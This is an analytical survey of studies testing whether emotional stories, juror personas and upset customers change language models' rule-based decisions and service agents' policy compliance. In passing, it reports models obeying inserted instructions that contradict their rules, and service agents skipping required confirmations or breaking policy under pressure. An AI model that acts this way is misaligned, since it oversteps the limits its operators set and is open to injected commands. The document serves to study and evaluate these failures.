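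In the triage case, a patient has a blood oxygen level of 92%, a pulse of 118 (the limit is 120) and confusion that comes and goes. The models gave this patient priority in 74.3% of runs, and the story changed the rate by −0.6 points, with an interval from −11.1 to +10.6. In the academic case, a student who missed a deadline has finished 40% of the work and has to submit a draft that demonstrates "substantial progress". This is the only one of the three cases whose criterion is a standard. The models approved the appeal in 76.7% of runs, and the story raised approvals by 8.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to +17.9, the largest drift for any scenario in the study.

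Two models account for the whole increase: the story raised Llama-3-8B's approvals by 50 points and Grok 4.1 Fast's by 36.8. If the eight models carry equal weight, approvals from the other six must have fallen by about 3.5 points on average. With 20 runs of each version, chance alone would produce a 50-point shift in a given model less than once in 200 tries. Chun and Elkins point out that they made many comparisons, so one was likely to look impressive, and they treat the result as a hypothesis for a further study. That caution is sensible, but the hypothesis is a strong one, because someone who understood the difference between rules and standards would have predicted an effect under a standard before seeing the data.

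The neutral text may have contributed to the difference. In discussing limitations, Chun and Elkins describe it as irrelevant filler such as weather reports and baseball scores. They argue that this makes the test harder to pass, because a desperate plea differs from a baseball score in as many ways as possible. But one sample they print is a polite request that the office decide "strictly according to the admissible information and applicable rules". Such a request could make a model stricter, which would widen the gap between the two versions. This hardly matters in a clear-cut refusal, where approvals are near zero anyway. In the unfinished assignment case, some of the 8.2 points could come from the request rather than the story. A third version with no added text would have separated the two effects.

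Because the criterion is a standard, responding to the story may not be a mistake either. Someone could reasonably think that 40% of an assignment is substantial progress for a student who was too ill to work for most of the term. The university would have to specify that "substantial" refers only to the amount of work done before it could call the drift an error.

The average approval rates also don't show whether the decisions were close. A rate of about 75% could mean that each model was undecided, or that six models always approved and two never did. A story could easily tip the decision only in the first case.

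### Immigration rules and the weakest models

After reviewers asked for a wider range of cases, Chun and Elkins added five scenarios from American immigration law. Each has a fixed test, such as whether a family sponsor earns at least 125% of the official poverty level or whether an applicant for citizenship has spent 913 days in the country. The same eight models gave 14,183 valid responses, and the drift was +0.8 points, with an interval from +0.4 to +1.1. The interval excludes zero, so the effect is statistically detectable, unlike in the main experiment, but it is well inside the equivalence range.

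Nearly all of the group's average drift comes from Llama-3-8B, which had a drift of +6.1 points (interval +3.2 to +8.7). That drift alone would give an average of about 0.8 across the eight models. Six of the others had a drift of exactly zero, and Mistral-7B had −0.2, so the average describes none of the models well. A bank or agency will use only one or a few models and needs the figure for each model it uses.

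The stories affected Llama-3-8B most, and it was also poor at applying the rules, passing only 45.4% of the positive controls in this extension. Its drift may therefore be a sign of general weakness at the task, although Mistral-7B passed only 40.5% and the stories hardly affected it. The other six models passed between 80% and 100%. General weakness doesn't explain the result for Grok 4.1 Fast, which passed every immigration control and showed no drift there, but apparently responded to the story about the unfinished assignment. A model that applies fixed limits well may still drift when the criterion is vague.

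The most distressing stories were in the asylum scenario, where applicants described torture and persecution. The models only had to decide whether each applicant had applied within 365 days, and all eight had a drift of zero. Chun and Elkins take this as evidence of robustness under maximum emotional pressure. They also warn that immigration law has waivers and exceptions, and that an extreme story can amount to a claim that one of them applies. They tried to choose rules that avoided this problem. In a real asylum office, a model that never reacted to such a story might miss a valid reason for a late application.

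### A 43% flip rate with stronger stories

No human readers had rated the stories in the main experiment, so they might have been too weak to persuade anyone. In a small pilot, Chun and Elkins had a more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 27 stronger stories. Some intensified the emotion, some hinted at favourable evidence and some appealed to authority or social pressure. The drift was only +0.6 points, with an interval from −3.6 to +4.8. But the flip rate was 43.2%, about fifteen times the rate in the main experiment, which Chun and Elkins do not explain.

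One possible explanation is that the stories had large effects in opposite directions, which cancelled out in the drift. The researchers checked that each story supported the wrong decision in its scenario, which was approval in the six refusal scenarios and refusal in the other three. But to produce the reported figures, the stories would have had to overturn about a third of the correct refusals and almost two thirds of the correct approvals, which would mean the models were not robust at all.

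A mistake in the analysis is more likely. If the program that calculated the flip rate compared decisions from different scenarios, many pairs would differ even if every decision was correct. With a third of the cases approved, two randomly chosen decisions disagree with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 44%. The flip rates for the three kinds of story were 48.2%, 42.6% and 42.3%, all near that value. The drift was also close to zero for each kind, which a pairing mistake would produce automatically. The first explanation requires large opposite effects to balance almost exactly in all three.

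The pilot's two main measures seem to contradict each other, so for now it is poor evidence that the models can withstand more persuasive stories. Counting the correct decisions in the raw responses for each scenario, with and without the stronger stories, could quickly settle the matter.

### Jurors who hear evidence they should disregard

Chun and Elkins claim that models resist emotional stories roughly 100 times better than people do. No people took part in their experiment, so the human figures come from earlier research on other tasks. They report effects as Cohen's *h*, a measure of the distance between two percentages. Moving from 50% to 65%, for example, gives an *h* of about 0.3. They put human framing effects between 0.3 and 0.8 and the effect on the models at 0.003.

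The factor of 100 is much less precise than it sounds because the models' effect can't be distinguished from zero, and small errors in a divisor that close to zero change the ratio greatly. At the far end of the main experiment's interval, the change is 1.7 points, or an *h* of about 0.036, and the lower human figure is only about eight times as large. "At least eight times smaller" would be a safer description, though it still assumes that the human figures apply.

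Many of those figures come from studies of how people choose between risky options. In the best-known example, 72% of participants chose a disease-control programme when the researchers described its results one way, and 22% when they described the same results another way. The participants in that study had no rule to apply and no story to disregard.

The closest comparison is with jurors, whom judges usually tell to disregard testimony that the law excludes. The meta-analysis mentioned at the outset, *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006), covered 48 studies, with 175 tests and 8,474 participants. It found that inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored. Chun and Elkins convert this effect into an *h* of 0.30 to 0.45.

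However, jurors face a harder task than the models did. Inadmissible evidence is often informative. A juror who hears about a previous conviction may reasonably think the defendant more likely to be guilty, but must set that thought aside for the sake of a fair trial. A hardship story contains no information about whether 672 is at least 680. Jurors also have to decide what happened from conflicting evidence, while the models received agreed facts and a numerical test. These differences probably explain some of the gap between jurors and models.

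The effect on jurors also varies between experiments. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) reviews research from the 1950s in which mock jurors awarded more money when told to disregard the defendant's insurance than when they heard about it without objection. Trying to suppress a thought may keep it in mind, or people may resent being told what they can consider. The abstract of *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence* also describes the opposite reaction, in which jurors try so hard to ignore damaging evidence that they lean towards the defendant.

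Sandberg and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 624 people read about a fatal shooting in a bar. One group heard nothing about the defendant's old conviction, a second heard about it without objection, and a third was also instructed to disregard it. A fourth received the instruction with additional help, including a reason for the exclusion and a request to commit in advance to disregarding such evidence. Conviction rates did not differ significantly across the four groups. The evidence of the old conviction had no detectable effect, so the instruction had nothing to correct. The fourth group convicted somewhat less often than the group that received the instruction alone, but the difference only just reached significance on a one-sided test. A single set of human participants can thus look almost as steady as the models did, so a fair comparison needs people and models to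 decide the same cases. Chun and Elkins call such a study the most important next step.

### Whether the result is trivial

Chun and Elkins give four replies to the objection that the models were only following instructions, as their developers train them to do. Jurors also receive instructions, but evidence they are told to ignore still affects them. The models' results hardly changed when the prompt no longer told them to ignore the story. Seven of the eight models abandoned the rules when a direct instruction contradicted them. Other researchers have found that models do respond to different kinds of framing, such as a change in the stated source of a text.

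The reply about direct instructions is the least convincing, because the sceptic would expect the same result. A model that simply does what it is told would disregard a story when the prompt excludes it, and would also obey a new instruction to disregard the rules. The test does show that a model that resists a sad story may still obey commands inserted into an application.

The second reply is better, particularly given the ablation that also removed the rules against personal stories. The models still had a complete set of criteria and an instruction to apply them strictly, but they had to infer from the criteria that hardship didn't count. In clear-cut cases they nearly always did. This ability is useful, and nobody could have taken it for granted, but it falls short of the general immunity that the comparison with people suggests.

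In another study, the same two researchers found that wording had a much larger effect than hardship stories. *When Prohibitions Become Permissions* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) gave 16 models 14 ethical scenarios and varied whether the prompt said someone should or should not take an action. Open-source models endorsed the prohibited action 77% of the time after a simple "should not", and 100% of the time after a more complicated negative. Commercial models did better but also changed their answers considerably. The scenarios had no loan limits or triage criteria for the models to apply, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Still, a lender that worries only about applicants' stories could be overlooking a larger risk in how it words its own rules.

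## Defendants' emotional statements to simulated jurors

Hardship stories hardly changed the models' decisions when a fixed test, such as a credit-score cut-off, settled the case. Criminal jurors have no such test. They decide whether the evidence proves guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and they may or may not believe the defendant. When language models act as jurors, the defendant's statement and background change some verdicts. In the largest such experiment, however, the models played characters with assigned political views, so a biased verdict may only reflect how well a model portrayed its character.

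### The JuryBench cases

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) introduces JuryBench, a set of 500 invented American criminal cases. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, wrote the cases to be controversial, and a practising lawyer checked them and flagged 67 for rewriting. In one case, a woman killed her partner with a single stab during a late-night fight. He had sent her threats, and no camera recorded the fight. The jurors can acquit her or convict her of one of several crimes.

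Each case has two possible defendants, one who fits a common stereotype and one who contradicts it, while the facts and evidence stay the same. Each defendant has a statement of around 15 sentences, which may justify the act, appeal to the jurors' emotions, express remorse or combine all three. The lawyer rated the statements from 1 to 5 for emotional force and for remorse.

The jurors are 12 personas, or fictional people for a model to play, whose politics range from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal). Twenty models played the jurors and judged both defendants, with and without their statements. Wu counts 432,000 decisions, although the design as described would give 480,000.

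### Verdicts with and without the statement

An expert gave every charge a severity score from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (the gravest crimes), with felonies above 5. The statement effect is the verdict's severity without the defendant's statement minus its severity with it, so a positive number means the statement helped the defendant. The table lists five of the 20 models.

| Model | Average statement effect | Milder verdict | Harsher verdict | No change |
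|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.55 | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% |
| Grok-4.3 | +0.31 | 18.7% | 12.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.11 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.39 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 | −0.59 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 69.9% |

Fifteen of the 20 models became harsher on average when defendants made emotional statements, and the mean change across all 20 was about −0.11 points. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 were at the two extremes. In their written reasons, some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt or found the statement inconsistent.

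Between 14% and 32% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. Sampling noise, which Wu does not report, probably explains some of these changes. But noise alone would make verdicts milder as often as harsher. The gaps of almost ten points for Gemini 3 Flash and nearly eight points for Qwen3 therefore suggest that the statements made Gemini 3 Flash more lenient and Qwen3 harsher. GPT-5.5's verdicts became milder almost as often as they became harsher.

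The statement may not have caused all of these shifts. The version without the statement has no neutral text of similar length in its place. The other version also adds an instruction to "especially consider the speech from the defendant", which could change a verdict by itself.

Wu also gave 25 of the cases to 12 Americans without legal training. Their verdicts stayed the same 70.2% of the time, became milder 13.3% of the time and harsher 16.5% of the time, which is similar to the results for many models. However, the participants chose a verdict both before and after reading the statement. Some may have kept their first answer to be consistent, which would not affect a model that judges each version separately.

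### Shared background, or a well-played part

The clearest pattern in JuryBench concerns the match between juror and defendant. Each defendant has an affinity score from −5 to +5, which estimates whether conservative or liberal jurors would feel closer to someone with that background. Wu multiplies this score by the juror's political score to get the background fit *M*. A defendant at +4 has a fit of +12 with a juror at +3 and of −12 with a juror at −3. For each model, Wu then fits the equation

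SE = α + β₁z(p) + β₂z(q) + β₃z(M)

where SE is the statement effect, *p* the emotional force of the statement and *q* its remorse. The function *z* puts the three factors on a common scale so that their coefficients are comparable.

The coefficient for background fit was positive and statistically significant in a large majority of models and significantly negative in none, so a statement tended to help a defendant more with jurors of a similar outlook. Emotional force helped in a modest majority of models but hurt the defendant in some, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Remorse made no clear difference in half of the models. Conservative jurors were harsher than liberal ones, whether or not they had read a statement.

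The ranking of the three factors is less secure when Wu adds terms for combinations of them. The coefficient for background fit alone is then significant in only four of the 20 models. This does not refute the result without the added terms, because those terms overlap heavily with the original ones and so make every estimate less certain.

A bigger problem is the persona confound, meaning that the experiment cannot separate a model's own bias from its simulation of someone else's. The prompt gives each juror a life story and adds, "Your role background may affect your decision." One juror played by GPT-5 Mini wrote, "As a father and small-business owner I trust the defendant." The model may itself be biased toward such defendants, or it may be portraying a man who is.

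Whether the result is a fault depends on what the model is used for. Lawyers sometimes rehearse a trial before people who resemble the likely jury, and Wu presents JuryBench as a tool for doing this with models. A simulated jury whose conservative and liberal members always agreed would be useless for that purpose, though the same indifference to politics would be desirable in a model that decides real cases.

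JuryBench does not establish that the simulation is accurate either. Nearly all the human participants placed themselves near the political centre, so Wu could not measure background fit in people. Wu also notes that people who read a case as text easily overlook the defendant's background. If real jurors overlook it too, models that respond to it strongly exaggerate its influence on jurors. A fair test would need strongly conservative and strongly liberal people to judge the same cases.

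### Models without an assigned outlook

In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) tested for bias without assigning the models political views. They asked GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as jurors in a sexual assault trial, using the transcript from an experiment Fraser and colleagues ran with human mock jurors in 2023. The models convicted in 21% of 2,304 responses, compared with 49% for the human jurors. The models' odds of convicting were 1.58 times higher for a White defendant than for a Black one, and 1.25 times higher for a dentist than for a landscaper. The human jurors had also been harsher on the White defendant.

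Before giving a verdict, the models had to rate how worried they were about appearing racist, which may have drawn attention to race. But a pilot without such questions found a bias in the same direction. A model can therefore treat defendants differently without being told to play a partisan, although the role of juror also has associations.

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, told models to act as judges proficient in Chinese law, again without any political views. They took 1,100 real judgments and varied one sentence at a time, such as one stating the defendant's gender, the presiding judge's religion or whether the court broadcast the trial online. Varying 65 such attributes produced 177,100 versions. The researchers left out cases in which the law makes an attribute relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery trial. The models had to decide the defendant's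 punishment, usually as a number of months in prison.

Across 15 models at temperature 0, changing an attribute changed the outcome in 7.5% to 58.8% of judgments, depending on the model, with a median of 17.3%. These figures include sampling noise, which can be large. For Amazon's Nova Lite, the figure rose from 18.6% at temperature 0 to 83.7% at temperature 1.

The researchers' measure of bias is more informative because it detects shifts in a consistent direction. They compared versions of the same judgment and tested whether each of 96 attribute values lengthened or shortened sentences. At the threshold they used, chance alone would make about ten values look significant. Fourteen of the 15 models had between 19 and 39 significant values, too many to plausibly attribute to chance.

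The individual effects could still be small. GLM 4, a Chinese model, gave women sentences about 3% shorter than men's. It gave penniless defendants sentences about 5% shorter than those of defendants with a million yuan in savings. On a five-year sentence, the difference is a little under two months for women and about three months for penniless defendants.

Two features of the design make the results harder to interpret. The prompt instructed the model to follow the inserted sentence when it contradicted the rest of the judgment, which may have made the attribute seem important. Some attributes also carry information about the crime. The level of the court was among those with the most widespread effects, and higher courts usually hear graver cases. A model that sentences more severely in a higher court may be inferring that the crime was serious, though that explanation doesn't work for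 the judge's religion.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models on short scenarios, also without a juror persona. One test concerned the virtuous victim effect, people's tendency to see someone as more moral because another person has harmed them. In the scenario, a student lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it undamaged or breaks it. On a nine-point scale of moral character, the models rated the student between 0.5 and 1.9 points higher when the classmate broke it. In an earlier study, people's ratings rose by 0.5 points.

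In a second scenario, a man sexually assaults a woman, and in one version she had at first consented to intimacy. People rated her character 0.9 points lower in that version, whereas Liu reports no such penalty from the models. That finding comes from only two versions of ChatGPT, because the other models gave no usable answers in at least one condition. Both ChatGPT versions rated the woman 9.0 out of 9 with and without the earlier consent. Ratings at the top of the scale could easily have hidden a small difference in how the models assessed her.

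Liu also tested halo effects, in which one favourable trait influences unrelated judgments. In a discrimination case, the models awarded between about 1.6 and 3 times as much against a prestigious company as against an ordinary one, compared with 3 times in Liu's human benchmark. The largest ratio came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Liu averaged up to ten valid answers per scenario, and if there were ten, leaving out the single $325 million award would reduce the ratio from about 3 to about 1.9.

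Professional prestige had weaker and less consistent effects. When four models sentenced an embezzler, they gave a doctor anywhere from about three months less to about 13 months more than a receptionist. The human benchmark was eight months more for the doctor. Changing an expert witness's university between Yale and Ohio State shifted the models' ratings of how likely a death sentence was by at most 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.5 for people. Because Liu used few runs and only one scenario per test, these results are best treated as starting points for larger studies.

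### Why a changed verdict may not be a mistake

A persona cannot explain most of the results from Liu, Hu and colleagues or Sun and colleagues, but all these experiments left room for judgment. A sentence can vary within a legal range, damages have no fixed amount, and moral character has no official scale. Even a weak influence can change such decisions, but it could rarely change the decision on a clear-cut loan application.

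JuryBench selected cases for this kind of uncertainty. On average, the most common verdict in a case accounted for 64.5% of the decisions, and only three of the 500 cases were unanimous. These figures confirm that the cases allowed more than one answer, but they combine 20 models and 12 jurors, so they do not measure how undecided any one model was when it played a particular juror.

Room for judgment also makes it harder to call a cue irrelevant, as with the student's unfinished assignment. The woman in the stabbing case tells the jury that her partner came at her with a bottle. If the jurors believe her, that supports self-defence, so a juror who then acquits may be weighing her testimony rather than acting out of pity. The same problem arises in Liu's scenarios, since a doctor who steals from patients arguably abuses a greater trust than a receptionist does, and a richer company may need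 a larger penalty to deter it.

### The missing control

To find out why a verdict changed, an experimenter could also vary the persona and the criterion for self-defence in the stabbing case. The same model would decide the case both as a juror with a political biography and with no biography. One version of the prompt would make the criterion more precise by stating that self-defence requires an attack in progress and that both sides agree the partner was walking away. Each combination would include either an emotional statement that adds no facts or neutral text of the same length.

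If the emotional statement changed verdicts only when the model had a biography, the persona would be the likely cause. If it also changed them without a biography, but not under the sharper rule, the model would be using the discretion that the ordinary jury instruction allows. If it changed them without a biography even under the sharper rule, the model would be failing to apply the rule. The experiment would also need a positive control, such as an agreed fact that the partner was attacking her.

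None of these studies includes the full control. Wu reports only decisions made with a persona. Hu and colleagues, Liu, and Sun and colleagues did not assign political views, but did not repeat their cases under a sharper rule.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the judge's persona in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*. They ran 30 Chinese civil cases with an ordinary simulated judge and then with four judges, each instructed to be either formalist, attentive to substance, highly empathetic or impatient. Kimi-K2.5, which also played the judge, compared the rulings with the real judgments and scored their quality. The ordinary judge scored 5.47, and the other four scored between 4.57 and 4.91. This suggests that a role instruction can affect the substance of a ruling as well as its tone. But the score measures quality rather than leniency, and the experiment did not vary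 a party's appeal for sympathy. The formalist instruction is also not a substitute for a sharper rule, because the law the judge had to apply stayed the same.

Half of the missing control could be added to JuryBench by running all 500 cases without a juror biography, for both defendants and with and without a statement. This would take 2,000 decisions per model, a twelfth of what the 12 jurors required. The runs couldn't measure background fit, because the juror would have no politics to match, but they would show whether the defendant's background and statement still affect the verdict when the model isn't playing a particular person.

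## Emotional customers and service agents bound by a policy

So far the models have read a case once and decided it. A customer-service agent is a language model that talks with a customer over many turns and uses tools, such as programs that look up an order or cancel a booking. A company policy limits what it may do, and a customer who hears "no" can plead, get angry or ask again. Such agents score low on one benchmark with emotional customers, but the benchmark has no published scores for calm customers for comparison.

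### Ten service desks and 594 emotional conditions

*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) contains 580 tasks in ten domains, including an airline, a shop, a phone company and a bank. The agent is a language model that receives the company's policy and a set of tools. A second language model, the user simulator, plays the customer and reveals the request bit by bit. In one task, an anxious customer wants to change the payment card and delivery address for an order.

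The customer's emotional condition combines one of 22 emotions with one of three levels each for politeness, urgency and trust, giving 594 possible conditions. The simulator receives the condition as a written instruction, and the goal of the task stays the same. The agent succeeds if the company's records end up correct and the customer has not abandoned the conversation. Each agent attempts every task three times. The researchers report the average success rate and a stricter measure, the share of tasks on which all three attempts succeed.

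| Agent | Model playing the customer | Average success | Success in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | 78.6% | 66.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | Qwen3-235B | 51.9% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3-235B | 55.9% | 32.2% |

GLM-5.3 had the best scores of any agent when GLM-5.2 played the customer, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the best when Qwen3-235B did. Changing the customer model moved GLM-5.3's average by almost 27 points, although the tasks and emotional instructions were the same. An effect of emotion would have to be very large to stand out against a difference of that size.

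The gap between the last two columns reflects inconsistency between runs. The published scores imply that about 47% of the tasks were solved in some runs but not in others by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and about 22% by GLM-5.3 with the easier customer. These tasks resemble close calls, so a customer's mood could plausibly affect the outcome. The scores cannot show whether it did, because the same variation appears when nobody changes the mood.

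### The missing neutral customer

Singh and colleagues conclude that agents perform substantially worse with emotionally variable users. Supporting that conclusion requires scores for the same agents with calm users. According to the appendix, each task also has a version without emotion for controlled comparisons, but the tables report scores only for emotional customers. A score of 55.9% therefore shows that the tasks are hard for the agent, but not how much of the difficulty, if any, comes from emotion.

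Much of the difficulty seems to have little to do with emotion. In an analysis of failed conversations, the most common fault was misreading what the customer wanted (15.9%), followed by taking actions in the wrong order (13.7%) and giving a tool the wrong details (12.9%). Neglecting the customer's feelings made up less than 1.7% of faults. This evidence is only indirect, because an upset customer may also be harder to understand.

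Comparing one emotion with another doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers had a model infer a plausible feeling from each customer's situation and request, so different emotions come with different tasks. The retail tasks include 17 of the 22 emotions, and the basketball tasks include only two. If agents do worse with frustrated customers than with proud ones, the frustrated customers may have had harder tasks. Many of the emotions are also pleasant. In the larger of two training sets the team produced the same way, about 59% of the customers were excited or at peace.

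The simulator is instructed to let a customer's emotion affect how much information the customer shares, so an irritable customer may withhold an order number that a calm one would have supplied. Emotion can therefore change which relevant facts the agent receives, as well as the text around them. A fair comparison between emotional and neutral customers would make sure that both disclose the same facts by the time the agent has to act.

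### A customer who can walk out

The simulated customer may also end the conversation early if dissatisfied, and the agent fails if the task is not yet complete. The permitted reasons include circular questions, delays and "purely transactional replies when you need reassurance", so an agent can follow the whole policy and still fail because it was curt.

Singh and colleagues report how often customers walked out only for the 7,048 conversations they ran to collect training data, not for the main test. Customers walked out of 526 of these conversations, which made up about 12% of all failures. The share was much higher in some domains. Walkouts made up 95 of 192 failures at the school desk, compared with one of 80 at the restaurant. Frustrated customers accounted for 13.7% of the walkouts and 9.1% of the other failures.

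A single score that combines the customer's patience with the agent's accuracy is a poor measure of whether the agent followed its rules, though counting walkouts is reasonable because a company wants its customers to stay until their problems are solved. The instructions for emotional customers also include permission to walk out. If the neutral simulator doesn't receive it, the two versions differ in more than emotion.

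An example from *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotion management, shows that a model can follow a policy and still leave a customer dissatisfied. The customer demanded a full refund 35 days after a purchase, although the policy allowed refunds only within 14 days, and threatened to leave bad reviews. One model repeated the policy at every turn, the customer grew angrier, and the conversation received a reward of −0.81. A version with extra training gave better service by acknowledging the customer's feelings, asking what was wrong and offering a remedy within the policy, and it received a reward of +0.38.

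### What the policy violations measure

Singh and colleagues also measured policy violations directly. Stronger models generally broke the policy less often than weaker ones, and small models generally broke it less often after the team trained them on successful conversations. But even among the stronger models, violation rates reached about 67% in some telehealth conditions and 91% in some telecom conditions.

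The researchers discuss the violations mainly as unconfirmed or unnecessary actions, so these figures don't mean that customers talked agents into forbidden favours nine times out of ten. The telecom policy, for example, requires an agent to list every change and get the customer's explicit confirmation before making it. An agent that makes a requested change without asking has broken the policy, even if the customer is happy with the result.

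Most tasks also ask for something the policy permits, because the researchers built them from valid sequences of actions. They rewrote only 23 tasks to add policy-related challenges, such as a customer who asks for a change to someone else's account. An emotional customer with a legitimate request gives the agent little chance to bend a rule out of pity. The benchmark is therefore better at measuring whether agents skip steps than whether they grant exceptions.

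To check that the tasks were feasible, the team had a human play the agent. In one published transcript, a hurried telecom customer wanted a new iPhone added to an account, and the human agent looked up the account and added the phone without asking for the required confirmation. The phone ended up on the account as the task required, so a score based on the final records would miss the breach. Determining whether the customer's impatience caused it would require the same conversation with a patient customer.

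### Emotional sentences before ordinary questions

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to the same questions with and without an emotional opening sentence. The sentence expressed happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise and left the facts of the question unchanged. The questions came from six standard tests covering mathematics, medicine, reading and social situations, among other subjects. Three models, Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered each version at temperature 0.

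Accuracy usually changed very little. It was especially stable on the mathematics and medical questions and varied more on social ones, where a speaker's feelings could more plausibly matter. Strengthening the wording from "I am sad" to "I am extremely sad" made only a modest difference on the medical questions. On 219 medical questions, sentences written by four graduate students gave results similar to those written by a model.

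The researchers also trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, which improved accuracy more reliably than using the same emotion for every question. Emotional wording may therefore help on some questions and hurt on others, with little effect on average accuracy. Some of these effects could come from adding any sentence at all, because the researchers compared the emotional prompts with the bare question.

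These results make it less likely that emotional wording in general confuses a model badly enough to explain low scores on service tasks. They are much weaker evidence about whether emotional appeals lead a model to break a policy. Sadness in a medical exam prompt doesn't favour one answer over another, but a customer's sadness favours approving a refund. The hardship stories in loan and triage decisions are a closer comparison because they also favour one outcome. However, they too involved a single prompt, whereas a customer in conversation can respond to a refusal.

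### When the policy allows generosity

A policy sometimes allows an agent to give an angry customer more because it makes the complaint a relevant fact. Under the airline policy in τ-Emotion-Bench, certain customers whose flights were cancelled can receive a certificate worth $100 per passenger, but only if they complain and explicitly ask for compensation.

Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, studied complaints in which the agent had much more freedom. Their benchmark contains 2,500 scenarios based on public complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery or ride-hailing companies. The agent may offer up to $200 in goodwill, a discretionary payment for bad service. The simulated customer reveals the full story gradually. GPT-5 scores the finished conversation on how respectfully the agent treated the customer, how well it handled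 the process and how fair the outcome was. The researchers separately record whether the customer gave up, to distinguish those cases from ones with a poor remedy.

The models offered very different amounts of compensation. Averaged over the five industries, Llama 3.3 70B offered about $13, DeepSeek-V4-Pro $41, GPT-5 $48 and Qwen3-32B $58. Models that offered more did not reliably handle complaints better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5 overall while offering less. Most models offered more for more serious failures, which is sensible because severity is relevant to compensation. GPT-5's average offer rose from about $42 for the least serious complaints to $60 for the most serious.

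Agents often made their first offer before they knew much about the complaint.

| Agent | First offer in first reply | In second reply | Later | No offer | Share of complaint known at first offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.8% | 48.2% | 9.2% | 11.8% | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.6% | 17.0% | 8.4% | 12.0% | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.0% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 19% |

Qwen3-32B nearly always offered money in its first reply, so a customer's persistence can't explain its readiness to pay. The opening complaint may have prompted the offer, or the model may treat compensation as the normal response to a complaint. Ng and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation, in which an early payment is an easy way to close the case. Persistence could still raise the amount after the first offer.

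The researchers also gave customers four communication styles that varied in assertiveness and warmth. They report that agents could become too accommodating with highly aggressive customers and too reactive with passive ones. This is the most direct evidence in the three studies that a customer's manner can affect an agent's decisions. But under a $200 limit, an agent that gives an aggressive customer $80 and a polite one $50 for the same failure breaks no fixed rule. The difference may still seem unfair to the polite customer, and a company that wants to avoid it could tie the amount to the type of failure.

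Repeated runs also show how large such a difference must be to mean much. When the researchers simulated the same 100 scenarios five times without deliberately changing anything, Qwen3-32B's average offer ranged from $57.50 to $70.90, and GPT-5's from $49.40 to $54.70. A $5 gap between two customer styles could be informative for GPT-5 if it persisted over repeated runs, but it would be well within the usual variation for Qwen3-32B.

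### Repeated pleading

None of these three studies reports a controlled test of whether repeated pleading makes an agent more likely to break its policy. Such a test needs a request that the policy clearly forbids, a customer who keeps appealing for an exception, and a matched customer who does not.

*PersonaChatBench* (2026) has 132 customer-service cases with a written policy and a correct outcome fixed in advance for each case. Every case runs once with each of several customer personas and three times with a neutral customer, which provides a baseline and some measure of sampling noise. Only a tool call counts as a decision, so an agent that promises a refund without issuing one has not approved it. However, the personas differ in how they talk, what they ask for and how they react to a refusal, so if one persona obtained more improper refunds, any of these differences could be the reason.

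Other benchmarks apply different kinds of pressure. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) describes one called PACT, in which users and managers press a model to take a shortcut that breaks a standing rule, in conversations without tools. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), the pressure comes from tasks that the agent cannot complete within its constraints. An agent that breaks a rule in this situation may be trying to finish its task, not acting out of sympathy.

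A test of pleading also has to separate the effect of emotion from that of repetition. Suppose an agent wrongly grants a late refund 2% of the time it is asked, whatever the customer's tone. If its answers were independent, a customer who asked ten times would get the refund with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If the calm customer asked only once, pleading would appear to raise the breach rate ninefold, though the whole increase came from repetition. Answers within one conversation are not independent, because the agent's earlier refusals are part of its input and may make it firmer or more likely to look for a compromise. The test should therefore compare the pleading customer with a calm one who makes the same request as many times, with the same facts and the same freedom to end the conversation.

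## Exceptions to a policy: human and model decisions compared

An agent that always follows its policy can still make a mistake by enforcing it where most people would make an exception. Suppose a shop takes back shirts only in their original condition, and a customer wants to return one that arrived torn. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave this case and nine others to 303 Americans and 13 language models. Of the people, 72.7% would have accepted the torn shirt, while the models refused it in the vast majority of runs.

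In the experiments on hardship stories, the same strictness counted as a success. A model that denied a mortgage to an applicant with a credit score of 672 had correctly applied a minimum of 680. DiSorbo and colleagues, however, treat it as a failure to match human judgment when a model refuses a business loan to an applicant who has been through hard times and is at 579, one point below the minimum. Whether strictness is a fault depends on whether the model should follow the stated rule or decide as people would.

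### Ten policies and six sizes of violation

Each scenario has a short policy and a request that violates it, written in six versions that vary the degree of the violation. In one scenario, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake will pay no more than $10, and the cheapest bag costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the version. In some scenarios, the versions differ in how sympathetic the request is. For example, an airline customer whose ticket allows no changes wants to fly home early to say goodbye to his father, who is going on holiday in one version and entering a hospice in another.

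Each participant saw all ten scenarios, each at one randomly chosen level, so about 50 people answered each version. The table shows some of their decisions.

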